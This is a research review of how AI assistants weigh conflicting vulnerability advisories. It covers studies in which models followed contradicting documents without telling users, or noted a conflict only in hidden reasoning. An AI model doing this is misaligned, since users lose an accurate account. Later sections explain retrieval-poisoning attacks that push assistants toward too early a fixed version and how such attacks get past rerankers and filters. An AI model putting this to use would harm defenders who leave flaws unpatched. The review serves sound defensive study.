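A model's answer about which source it trusts doesn't reliably predict which one it will choose. The researchers compared models' answers to direct questions about credibility with their choices, across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139, the model favoured the same source type in both, but its stated preference was stronger. In 38, it said it preferred one type but its choices favoured the other. A developer who asks an assistant whether it trusts NVD or the vendor may therefore get an answer that doesn't match how it treats their records.

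Nothing in the tables showed which value was right, so declining to answer would have been reasonable. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and showed the sources, nine models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, and seven of those gave it less than 4%. The other four models (three of the Qwen models and the largest Llama) gave it between 40% and 56%. The ranking of sources stayed much the same.

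### Repetition beats the source

The researchers then set one government table against a claim from social media, the least trusted type, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average shift towards the social media claim |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.04 points |
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.90 points |
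| One table that named two users as its sources | 6.17 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice, but stayed with the government's claim when a single table named both users. Unlike a second user, a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it moved the models' answers almost as far, which suggests that they responded mainly to seeing the text again.

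Repetition also worked without any source. In most cases, two copies of an unattributed table beat one table with a named source.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar effect with real web pages. The study collected 15,058 passages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and tested four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. In one experiment, where all the passages opposed the model's initial answer, paraphrases of a single passage changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while passages with distinct content changed 63% to 68%.

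The advantage of paraphrases is less clear than those percentages suggest. Paraphrases changed the answer in more cases, but when an answer changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct passages. The passages had no source names or dates, so the study can't show whether naming a trusted source would have reduced the effect.

Naphade also found that models gave more weight to passages near the start of the prompt, and that their answers matched the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. This agreement doesn't prove that the models followed the majority, because a model may have favoured the same answer before it saw any passages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. When asked which passage had influenced it most, Llama 3.1 70B named the right one for 26% of 200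 questions. The citation in an assistant's answer may therefore not identify the record that determined the version number.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found a less consistent effect of repetition. Models read a simulated social media feed and then rated statements from it. Repetition raised truth ratings more than other ratings only for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated statements higher on everything, which suggests that they had become more familiar but not specifically more believable. Rating a single statement is different from choosing between two that conflict, so this result doesn't contradict the 13-model test, but it shows that the size and nature of the effect depend on the model and the task.

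### Can a warning or extra training stop it?

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the government source, and it worked better against plain repetition than against two separate users who agreed. In most cases, though, it did not restore the original ranking.

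They had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task. They kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B unchanged and trained another to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimised this quantity:

```
Loss = 0.2 × KL(original without repetition, tuned without repetition)
     + 0.8 × KL(original without repetition, tuned with repetition)
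```

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the tuned model close to its original source preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer in response to repetition. The training examples used newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The final system's prompt also included an instruction to consider credibility.

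| Government source against | Version of the model | Preference for government, no repetition | Shift caused by repetition | Preference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unattributed table | Original | 29.6 | 45.9 | −16.3 |
| An unattributed table | Tuned and prompted | 21.5 | 9.55 | 12.0 |
| A social media user | Original | 3.4 | 33.2 | −29.8 |
| A social media user | Tuned and prompted | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

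The last column is the third minus the fourth. The paper's headline figure, a cut of up to 79.2% in the repetition effect, comes from the comparison with an unattributed table. The cut was nearly as large for social media users (78.3%), but the tuned model's remaining preference for the government was only about two points, and a third copy of the social media table might well have reversed it. The researchers fine-tuned only this one small model, and they don't know whether the method works for other kinds of conflict.

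### What this might mean for advisories

NVD is run by NIST, a US agency, so models may favour it over the other records if they treat it as a government source. That would be unhelpful when NVD's version range is out of date, or when the user is asking about a Linux distribution's own package. The experiment included no source resembling a vendor writing about its own product or a platform such as GitHub, so it is unknown whether a model would rank Apache above or below NVD on a Log4j question.

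Repetition probably matters more, because vulnerability databases copy from one another. Suppose NVD and two sites that republish its data all imply that 2.8.3 is fixed, while the vendor's corrected notice gives 2.8.4. If the retriever returns all four pages, the wrong version appears three times under three names. This resembles the arrangement with two tables from different users, which produced the largest shift. The preference for government sources and the effect of repetition would then both favour the wrong answer.

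Copying can also favor the vendor's account. If the vendor wrote the CVE description and named a fixed version in it, that version may reach the model three times, through the CVE record, NVD and GitHub, while a version range added by NIST's staff may appear only once. The text that other sites have copied most has the advantage, though how often a text is copied has little to do with its accuracy.

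These are inferences, and the experiment behind them differs from real use of a security assistant. It used older open-weight models and read their answers from the probability of a single letter, without step-by-step reasoning or a written explanation. The conflicting values were designed to be equally plausible. A real advisory may link to the fixing commit or explain that an earlier fix failed, and a capable model could use that evidence to choose.

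### Do models also prefer particular publishers?

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but the names of different real sources, and asked which was better. Several models strongly preferred some sources, and larger models usually had stronger preferences. Models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

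The preferences depended on the subject, which is encouraging for vulnerability questions. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% for those on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A model might likewise favour Debian's notice when asked about a Debian package, though nobody seems to have tested this.

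The form of a source's name also affected the choice. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the prompt gave its full name, but only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle. An assistant may therefore treat "National Vulnerability Database" and "nvd.nist.gov" differently, even though both refer to the same source.

Khan and colleagues told the models not to favour any source in a test on 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The instruction did little to reduce the models' source preference and sometimes increased it. More specific instructions worked better on a shopping task. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. By analogy, "use the advisory for the user's own distribution" may work better than "be unbiased", because it gives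 the model a criterion to apply.

Source preferences also appear in recent models that run their own searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. For the four most common websites in each area, the model significantly preferred or avoided the source in 110 of 144 model-source combinations. A typical preferred source gained 15 percentage points in selection rate, and a typical avoided one lost 18.

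They also compared items when one met exactly one more requirement than the other:

| Source of the less suitable item | Source of the more suitable item | How often the agent chose the less suitable item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These medians overstate the effect of the source's name. The researchers used the same searches to decide which sources were "preferred", and items from those sources may have had advantages that the list of requirements didn't cover. To address this, Song and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they kept each item's title and content the same and swapped only the displayed sources. Showing a preferred source's name raised an item's selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points for shopping and by 2.5 to 24 points for hotels and papers.

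Agents preferred the familiar shop more strongly when information was missing. When a request mentioned a price but neither product page gave one, agents sometimes reasoned that the familiar shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both pages reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 percentage points across all five models tested. Vulnerability records often omit the version that fixes the flaw or the reason for a severity rating, so an assistant may also rely on the publisher's reputation when those details are missing.

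The study also shows one way such a preference can arise. The researchers trained three small models to choose the more suitable of two products, which were labelled with made-up shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally suitable. With balanced training data, the figure stayed close to 50%. If a model's training often rewarded answers that matched NVD, the model could learn to follow NVD even when NVD is wrong, but no study has checked this for any vulnerability database.

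### Does the model recognise what kind of conflict it has?

Choosing one record is only sometimes the right response. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, built a benchmark of 458 general-knowledge questions, with about nine web search results for each. Trained annotators sorted the questions by how the results related to one another, and the researchers defined a suitable response for each kind. The vulnerability examples below are not from the benchmark:

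| Relation between the results | Questions | Suitable response | Vulnerability example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | Two databases give the same fixed version |
| Complementary | 115 | Combine the answers | Debian and the library's author fix the flaw in different packages |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Present both sides neutrally | Red Hat and NVD rate attack complexity differently |
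| Outdated information | 62 | Use the newer information | NVD's range predates the CNA's correction |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the wrong source | A range leaves out a vulnerable release |

When asked to identify the kind of conflict, the five models tested were right 53% to 65% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of their responses handled the conflict suitably. Telling the models the correct kind of conflict raised that share by about 24 percentage points on average.

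The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode show where it had trouble:

| Relation between the results | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the kind | Prompt gives the correct kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

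With an ordinary prompt, the model did worst when sources held different opinions, either giving only one view or heavily favoring it. On a severity question, that would mean reporting one CVSS score as if nobody disputed it. When the model predicted the kind of conflict before answering, its score on questions with differing opinions doubled. Its score fell slightly on questions with no conflict, where it sometimes added doubt that the sources didn't justify.

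Telling the model the correct kind of conflict helped least when the conflict came from outdated or false information, which is the most dangerous kind in a question about fixed versions. Being told that one record is out of date doesn't identify which one, and some search results had no available date. This result covers only 67 questions, and only five involved misinformation, too few to show much about how models handle false records. A model did all the grading, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 test cases.

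### Do the newest models notice and report conflicts?

Recent models can detect conflicts well when asked to look for them. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found 90% of the conflicts in a collection of test sets, and 97% of the conflicts it reported were real.

Answering correctly despite a conflict is harder. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models' scores with consistent and with conflicting evidence. GPT-5.1's score fell by 20 to 55 percentage points across eight comparisons, in one case from 90.17% to 46.74%. With conflicting evidence, it outscored the older GPT-4o in only three of the eight, so the newer model was not reliably better at resolving conflicts.

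Models also often fail to mention a conflict to the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models had already gotten right. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses flagged the contradiction. The most common failure was to follow the document without comment. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the problem in their reasoning, which many chat products hide by default, but left it out of the answer.

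The test compared a document with the model's memory, not with another document. A conflict between two records in the same prompt should be easier to notice because the model can see both version numbers. But if the retriever supplies only one record, the model can check it only against memory, which is unreliable for vulnerabilities. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, researchers gave ChatGPT real CVE identifiers and asked it to write the advisory details. They judged 95% of its descriptions totally different from the real ones, and none similar. Newer models may remember famous flaws such as Log4Shell better, but not flaws published after their training ended.

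### What have researchers tested on vulnerabilities?

Some of the researchers behind ProveRAG studied what happens when an assistant retrieves the wrong text. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, asked three open-weight models how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious CVEs, 50 from each year between 2016 and 2025. They compared answers without retrieval with answers based on three kinds of text:

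- *valid*, the flaw's own NVD description
- *generic*, a short definition of what a CVE is
- *incorrect*, the description of a different CVE, usually one with the same final digits but another year

For CVE-2024-5756, a database flaw in a WordPress email plugin, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly when given the valid description. With no retrieved text, it described a flaw in VMware's server software. With the incorrect description, it explained a flaw in a different WordPress plugin but still called it CVE-2024-5756.

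The study's measure, LEA, estimates where each word or part of a word (token) in an answer came from. The model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers. LEA checks whether the vector for an answer token adds anything new to the vectors for the question, then checks again after adding the retrieved text:

| New compared with the question alone? | Still new after adding the retrieved text? | Where LEA attributes the token |
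|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model's own knowledge |
| Yes | No | The retrieved text |
| No | No | The question |

The LEA score is the share of answer tokens in each group. On held-out CVEs, the share attributed to retrieved text distinguished valid retrieval from generic or no retrieval with 93% to 97% accuracy, depending on the model. But answers based on the wrong CVE scored almost the same as answers based on the right one. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that models often assume the supplied text is correct and build on it.

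LEA takes its vectors from the model's first layer, before the model has combined words into a wider meaning, so the test probably comes close to checking whether an answer token also appears in the retrieved text. That would explain why it cannot detect a wrong source, since an answer that repeats the wrong advisory shares many words with it. The models may also have had little chance to notice the error. The NVD description of CVE-2024-5756 doesn't include its identifier, and if the substituted descriptions lacked theirs, nothing in the prompt would have shown that they described other flaws.

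The experiment shows that a model can accept a single wrong record. It did not test models on conflicting records, so it provides no evidence on whether a model would choose NVD, the vendor or GitHub.

Zhou and colleagues, whose retrieval system the previous section described, did study conflicting vulnerability information, but the conflict was between older and newer versions of the same CVE record. They took their data only from the official CVE List and NVD, partly to keep inconsistencies between less authoritative sources out of it. They then trained two small models on pairs of texts, with the updated record as the preferred answer and the old one as the rejected answer. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

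```
Loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(new) / P₀(new)) − log(P(old) / P₀(old)) ] )
```

P is the probability the model in training assigns to a text, P₀ is the probability before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the updated text becomes more likely relative to the old one. This teaches a model to favour updates, which doesn't help when two databases' current records disagree.

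The training alone achieved little. Without retrieval, the two trained models scored 0.24 and 0.26 for answer correctness, while five untrained models scored 0.29 to 0.36. Most of the full system's improvement therefore came from finding the right text. With the new retriever, one trained model matched the untrained GPT-4o mini. The other did slightly better, but it is unclear whether training was the reason, because the trained and untrained systems used different underlying models.

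The paper's introduction also swaps the labels on its two main results. It says that correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and faithfulness (how far the retrieved text supports the answer) from 0.36 to 0.88, but in the results table the first pair of figures is for faithfulness and the second for correctness. The gain in faithfulness looks large because the starting figure, 0.49, is the new retriever's score with GPT-4o mini. An ordinary retrieval system scored 0.70, only 0.06 below the new system's best score.

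A third paper, *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025), does address disagreement between databases. It describes conflicting CVSS scores as normal and proposes training a model on assessments from NVD, Red Hat, GitHub and others, so that it learns how each one tends to score. Such a model might explain a conflict instead of just listing the scores, for example by pointing out that one vendor regularly rates internal attacks as less severe than another does. That could work for severity, where organisations do score in consistent ways. It would help less with fixed versions, because knowing how a database usually errs doesn't show whether a particular release contains the patch.

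## Can an attacker decide the outcome by making one record the easiest to retrieve?

An attacker could probably decide the outcome this way in some cases, but no published study seems to have tested the whole attack on vulnerability advisories. Researchers have repeatedly changed assistants' answers to general-knowledge questions by planting a few texts, and one team misled security assistants about real CVEs with a single false write-up. When advisories disagree, an attacker may not need to invent anything, because a reputable database may already contain the wrong answer.

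### What the attacker wants

Suppose an attacker can exploit a known flaw and wants organisations to leave it open. An assistant that understates the severity helps, because the organisation then patches later. An assistant that gives too early a fixed version also helps, because the organisation installs a release that still has the flaw. The attacker doesn't have to break into the assistant to get either answer. Influencing which documents the retriever returns may be enough, and there are three ways to try:

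| What the attacker does | Example | Is the text false? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a genuine but lenient record | Raises the search rank of GitHub's 4.2 for CVE-2026-48776 above NVD's 9.1 | Not invented, and perhaps not wrong |
| Keeps an outdated copy prominent | Draws traffic to a page that still gives 2.8.3 as parselib's fixed version after the maintainers changed it to 2.8.4 | Wrong now, though the publisher once believed it |
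| Adds a new copy that sides with one record | Publishes a page that repeats 2.8.3 and cites the database that lists it | Repeats someone else's mistake |

An attacker can promote a genuine record without writing anything new about the flaw. This tactic is better suited to targeting assistants that search the open web, where people can manipulate rankings, as Zhou and colleagues warned. A company's private index is harder to influence from outside.

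Even without an attacker, an index that a company built before an advisory was corrected keeps the old text until someone refreshes it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an attack on document assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot whose effects can continue after someone removes the malicious file. The old text of an advisory could similarly continue to affect an assistant's answers after the correction.

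New copies attract little suspicion because republishing vulnerability records is normal. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, reproduces the text of CVE records with their publication and update times. Its page for CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in an Amazon toolkit for AI agents, repeats the advice to upgrade to version 0.8.5. That copy is legitimate, but a retriever that scores only the wording would give a similar score to an altered copy with an earlier version number in the same sentence.

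### Why real disagreement gives cover

A simple check for fabrication is to look for a reputable source that supports the claim. This should catch an invented fixed version, but it will accept a wrong one that a major database lists. For example, NVD would have appeared to confirm a blog post that recommended LibTIFF 4.0.10 as the fix for CVE-2018-19210, although that release lacked the patch.

Looking for contradictions doesn't expose the attacker either, since honest sources also contradict each other. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of two vitamin D guidelines, one from 2010 recommending 400 international units and one from 2020 recommending 600 to 800. An ordinary assistant puts both in the prompt and may not mention the conflict. With vulnerability records, a difference in the fixed version could come from a correction, a backport, a careless editor or an attacker.

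Agreement between genuine sources can also trigger false alarms in a poisoning detector. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across the retrieved documents. With its balanced settings, it raised false alarms on 13% of unpoisoned results. The rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of results in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. That sample is small, but results about a CVE often contain several passages that agree, because the databases copy one another.

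Planted texts also succeed more often when they avoid open contradiction. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack designed for assistants that try to resolve conflicts between sources. A model graded how directly each planted text contradicted accepted facts, from 0 (no conflict) to 3 (direct contradiction). The new attack's texts averaged 1.1 to 1.3 across the three sets of questions, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 for texts from three earlier attacks. The new attack had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 tests against such assistants.

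Naming official-sounding sources helped the attack only a little in that study. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the victim model, it raised the success rate from 54% to 61% against one conflict-resolving method and from 79% to 80% against another. But those endorsements were invented, and a genuine NVD page might influence models more, since models in the earlier experiments favoured government sources.

### What a planted text has to do

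In 2024, a study of retrieval poisoning set out two conditions for a planted text. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call them the retrieval condition and the generation condition:

```
Retrieval condition:   the text is among the k passages retrieved for the question
Generation condition:  given that text alone, the model produces the attacker's answer

Attack success rate = target questions that get the attacker's answer
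                      ÷ all target questions
```

Their comparisons show why an attacker needs both conditions. On Natural Questions (NQ), a public set of factual questions, texts that met only the retrieval condition always reached the prompt but produced the attacker's answer for 3% of questions. Texts that met the generation condition, with no special effort to rank well, succeeded for 69%, because the retriever returned only about half of them. Texts designed for both conditions succeeded for 97%. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, also considers an attack complete only when both conditions hold.

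A genuine but lenient record probably already meets the generation condition. If the model receives only an advisory that gives 2.8.3 as the fixed version, it is unlikely to answer 2.8.4. Fayyazi and colleagues saw models accept even the description of a different CVE when it was the only text supplied. But the condition only covers a record supplied alone, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed when the prompt also contains the correct advisory.

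### How well does retrieval poisoning work?

Zou and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets, NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker knew the questions and could add five texts for each one, but could not read the collection or use the assistant. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded for 97% of the NQ questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS-MARCO questions.

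We can learn little from those figures about how a model chooses between conflicting records, because the model saw almost no competing evidence. The attacker planted five passages for each question, and the retriever returned five. On average, about 4.8 of the retrieved passages were the attacker's on NQ, and practically all of them were on HotpotQA.

Later studies made the attacker's task harder. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited the attacker to one planted document per question, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had done. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a reranker to the assistant under attack. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of passages that look harmless when a filter examines them separately. In every study in the table, the attacker knew the target question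 and could add text to the collection.

| Study | Planted texts per question | Passages given to the model | Other access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 5 | None | 88–99% across eight models |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 5 | None | 61–91% across four small models |
| Yang and colleagues, with a reranker | 1 | 5 | Knew the reranker | 59% on NQ, 32% on MS-MARCO |
| Zhang and colleagues, *InceptionRAG* | 2 | 10 | Could query the assistant | 88% on NQ, 90% on HotpotQA, with Gemini 2.0 Flash |
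| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 5 | None | 57–83% with GPT-5.2 and no conflict resolution |

The number of planted texts matters a lot. When Lu and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate fell to between 22% and 46%. Their own attack did much better, but some of its tests were easy. For NQ, they added 100 planted documents to only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. The attack succeeded for 61% to 63% of questions in the more realistic MS-MARCO test, which had 9,139 genuine passages.

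The reported success rates also vary between runs. With Llama 3 8B on NQ, the rate is 88% in the main experiment but 71% in a later comparison of retrievers, apparently with the same settings. A difference of a few points between attacks is therefore weak evidence that one works better.

Their results show that the top-ranked text doesn't always determine the answer. For NQ, a PoisonedRAG document ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack succeeded for only 30% to 46%. A ToxicRAG document ranked first for 47%, and that attack succeeded for 86% to 91%. The ranking figures count any planted document, including one meant for another question, so they only roughly indicate how often the intended document ranked first. Even so, making one advisory the easiest to retrieve doesn't guarantee that the attacker decides the answer.

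Rerankers stopped many of the older attacks. In Yang and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B on NQ, a reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 73% to 35% and that of one version of the 2025 single-document attack from 86% to 3%. Yang and colleagues' new attack reached 72% with five planted texts, but it assumed the attacker knew which reranker the assistant used. On MS-MARCO, preparing the attack for a different reranker lowered its success rate from 53% to 39%.

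The system under attack in these tests was weak, answering only 37% of the NQ questions correctly without any attack, even with the reranker. The researchers had also trained the reranker on similar questions and added the user's question to every candidate text before scoring it, so an off-the-shelf reranker may protect less.

More importantly for advisories, a reranker removes texts that match the question poorly. GitHub's page about a CVE matches a question about that CVE even if it lists the wrong fixed version, so there is no obvious reason for a reranker to rank it lower.

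The *InceptionRAG* experiments show that filters have similar limits. On NQ, a filter that looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention held older attacks to a success rate of at most 17%, but the new attack reached 72%. The attacker could adapt the texts by sending the assistant up to 25 queries per question. Outsiders can do that with a public chatbot but usually not with a company's internal tool. Larger models were also more vulnerable to this attack in the experiments.

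Of these studies, *PURPOSE* comes closest to testing rival documents against each other, because a single planted text competes with up to four genuine ones. With GPT-5.2, the planted text succeeded outright for 57% to 83% of questions, depending on the question set. The rate fell to 6% to 21% when the assistant used AstuteRAG, a method that compares the retrieved passages with what the model already knows. With Llama 3.3 70B, the planted text still succeeded outright for 67% to 77% of questions when AstuteRAG was used. Another method, FaithfulRAG, made GPT-5.2 slightly more vulnerable than it was with no conflict resolution. Having the correct text in the prompt therefore does not guarantee a correct answer.

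### Does the attack carry over to advisories?

The general tests assumed that the attacker knew the question beforehand, which is a strong assumption for ordinary conversation. Questions about a CVE are easier to predict, which helps the attacker. Users almost always include the identifier, and they usually want to know how serious the flaw is or which version fixes it. Any page about the flaw is likely to contain the identifier too, so a new copy has a good chance of being retrieved.

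Because the records are nearly identical, a small change can also alter which version most of the retrieved pages give. Suppose the software keeps the top five pages, and three give the correct version, 2.8.4, while two give 2.8.3. If a new page giving 2.8.3 replaces one of the correct pages, three of the five now give the wrong version. In the experiments on source preference, repeating a claim often outweighed a more trusted source.

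A small collection can limit the advantage of ranking first. If an index contains only four pages about a little-known flaw and the software keeps five, the model gets all four however they rank. A well-known flaw such as Log4Shell has so many pages that one more is unlikely to matter, and the model may produce the right answer from its training. An attacker would have the best chance with a flaw that has more pages than the software keeps but few that give the correct version. Software that removes near-duplicates could also help the attacker by dropping a correct record that shares its text with a wrong one.

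Direct lookup removes most of an attacker's opportunity to decide the outcome this way. An assistant that asks NVD, GitHub and OSV for a record by its CVE identifier gets that record however prominent other web pages are. The attacker would have to change the record itself, which few people can do. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers might maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but changes to the main vulnerability records have to go through a CNA, NIST's staff or a database's curators. A CNA could still mislead an assistant without manipulating search results, by publishing a lenient score for its own product.

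Rival records are the other main obstacle, but how much they help depends on whether the model can judge between them. AstuteRAG protected GPT-5.2 on general questions partly because the model could compare the documents with what it had learned in training, which would not cover a flaw published later. If the prompt contains two conflicting version numbers for a new CVE and no explanation of either, the model may have to rely on the publisher's reputation or the number of copies.

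Success rates from these experiments shouldn't be read as forecasts for security assistants. *Confundo* (2026), another poisoning study, argues that existing methods fail to capture the true risk under realistic conditions. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) points to recent benchmarks with several competing attackers, where a lone attacker's success rate can be misleading. Advisories add a similar complication because honest publishers already supply competing answers.

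### The closest tests on security assistants

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested security agents, which are assistants that can also use tools and try out exploits. They wrote plausible guides to 11 real CVEs and gave them to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Each guide made a false technical claim about the flaw, typically that some protection would hinder an attacker. An agent that accepts such a claim may dismiss a real vulnerability, and an attacker would want the same result from an understated severity score.

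| CVEs | Number | What Claude Opus 4.6 did with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented, including Log4Shell | 3 | Rejected all three |
| Published after the model's training data ended | 8 | Accepted seven and rejected one |

The exception was a flaw in the database software Redis. An older Claude model accepted the false claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it based on knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts. A separate test used practice hacking challenges with no competing information. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted the false guide in all nine challenges they attempted, and Claude accepted it in all five it attempted.

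Park and colleagues attribute the results to what the agent could check. It rejected false claims that the available source code contradicted. When the code didn't settle whether a claim was true, the result depended on the model's knowledge, and the agent often accepted false claims about how outside software behaves at run time. This explanation fits the data well, but the researchers assigned each CVE to a category partly based on whether the agent had accepted the claim, so the categories are better at describing these results than at predicting new ones.

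A fixed version could fall into any of these categories. An agent with the source code of release 2.8.3 could check it for the patch, but a chatbot with only two advisories could not. For a new CVE, the chatbot is in much the same position as the agents that accepted the false guides, except that it may also have a correct advisory. In Park and colleagues' tests, agents adopted the false claims much less often when the search returned correct competing documents.

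*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh et al., 2025) studies an assistant that explains suspicious network traffic and recommends a response. Small changes to the assistant's knowledge base made its recommendations less specific and less practical. This is further evidence that security assistants depend on the quality of their documents, but the study did not test conflicting advisories.

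Neither study tested whether making one of several advisories that actually disagree easier to retrieve changes the score or fixed version that the assistant gives. The attack is plausible given its individual steps, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it from start to finish. The studies also don't describe a real incident of this kind. However, people do plant misleading security material. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found fake and malicious exploit code in public repositories.

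### Which wrong answer would do the most harm?

| Wrong answer | Likely result | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Severity too low | The team patches late | News of attacks, or CISA's list of exploited flaws |
| Severity too high | The team patches early and delays other work | A look at the vector, or a second score |
| Fixed version too early | The team installs a vulnerable release and closes the ticket | A scanner with a correct range, a code check or a test exploit |
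| Fixed version too late | The team upgrades further than it needs to, or can't find the release | The maintainer's release notes |

An understated score is the easier answer for an attacker to get, because databases often disagree about severity and one of them would usually have a genuine lower score to promote. The damage is also easier to undo, because the flaw stays in the team's backlog and the team can move it up when attacks begin.

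An overstated score is of little use to an attacker who wants one particular flaw to stay unpatched. Overstating the scores of other flaws could draw staff away from that one, but a single inflated score in a long queue would probably have little effect, so the attacker would have to change many answers.

A fixed version that is too early does the most damage because it takes the flaw off the team's list of flaws to fix. If the team's scanner relies on the same wrong record, its next scan will report the vulnerable release as safe and seem to confirm the assistant's answer. This error is less common in genuine records than lenient scores are, but it is not rare. Kim and colleagues found that NVD's range of affected versions ended too early for about a quarter of the C and C++ flaws they checked.

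A model's training may not help it detect the error. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that ten language models specify when they write code. At least nine often chose the same vulnerable releases, such as version 2.31.0 of the Python library `requests`. The study attributes this to training data, which contains far more text about older releases than recent ones. A slightly outdated version number may therefore match what the model learned in training, even without an attacker's involvement.

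Independent checking is difficult too. Chen and colleagues tested programs that identify affected versions and found that many treat every change in a patch as part of the fix. One program that uses a language model to pick out the relevant changes still failed 35% of the time.

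## What should an assistant do when the records disagree?

An assistant should choose a source for each field, because the organisation that knows most about fixed versions may be a poor judge of severity. If it always trusts one database, it will repeat that database's mistakes. It should also tell the user when the records differ, and leave the decision to a person when the difference changes what the user should do.

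### Whom to believe about versions

The vendor is the best source on which versions are affected and which are fixed. Its engineers wrote the patch, and they can search the build history to see which releases contain it and which older release lines received a backport. If the software came from a Linux distribution, the relevant vendor is the distribution, because it built the package the user installed. The assistant therefore has to find out where the user got the software before choosing an advisory.

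A vendor's advisory can still leave out older releases, and a reader may take the silence to mean that they are safe.

For libraries that developers install with npm, Maven or pip, GitHub's reviewed advisories and OSV have an advantage over NVD. OSV describes versions by each ecosystem's own rules, as Mandl and Mandl explain, so a program can compare them directly with the installed version. GitHub's advisories also link to the right fix most of the time. *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) checked these links for 373 NVD records and found at least one correct fix for 352 (94.4%). A person who has the fix can check a version against the code instead of trusting any database.

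That advantage is mostly in format, since GitHub's version lists for Java libraries were little more reliable than NVD's, and some GitHub records named the wrong package. If the maintainers have published their own advisory, an assistant should put that first.

### Whom to believe about severity

The evidence does not justify discounting vendor scores by default, although vendors have an obvious interest in low scores for their own products. NIST officials told government auditors that submitters might provide biased scores and that NVD's analysts add value by checking them. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST gave no evidence of such bias. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors who differ from NVD tend to score higher, but their coefficients put vendors slightly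 below NVD.

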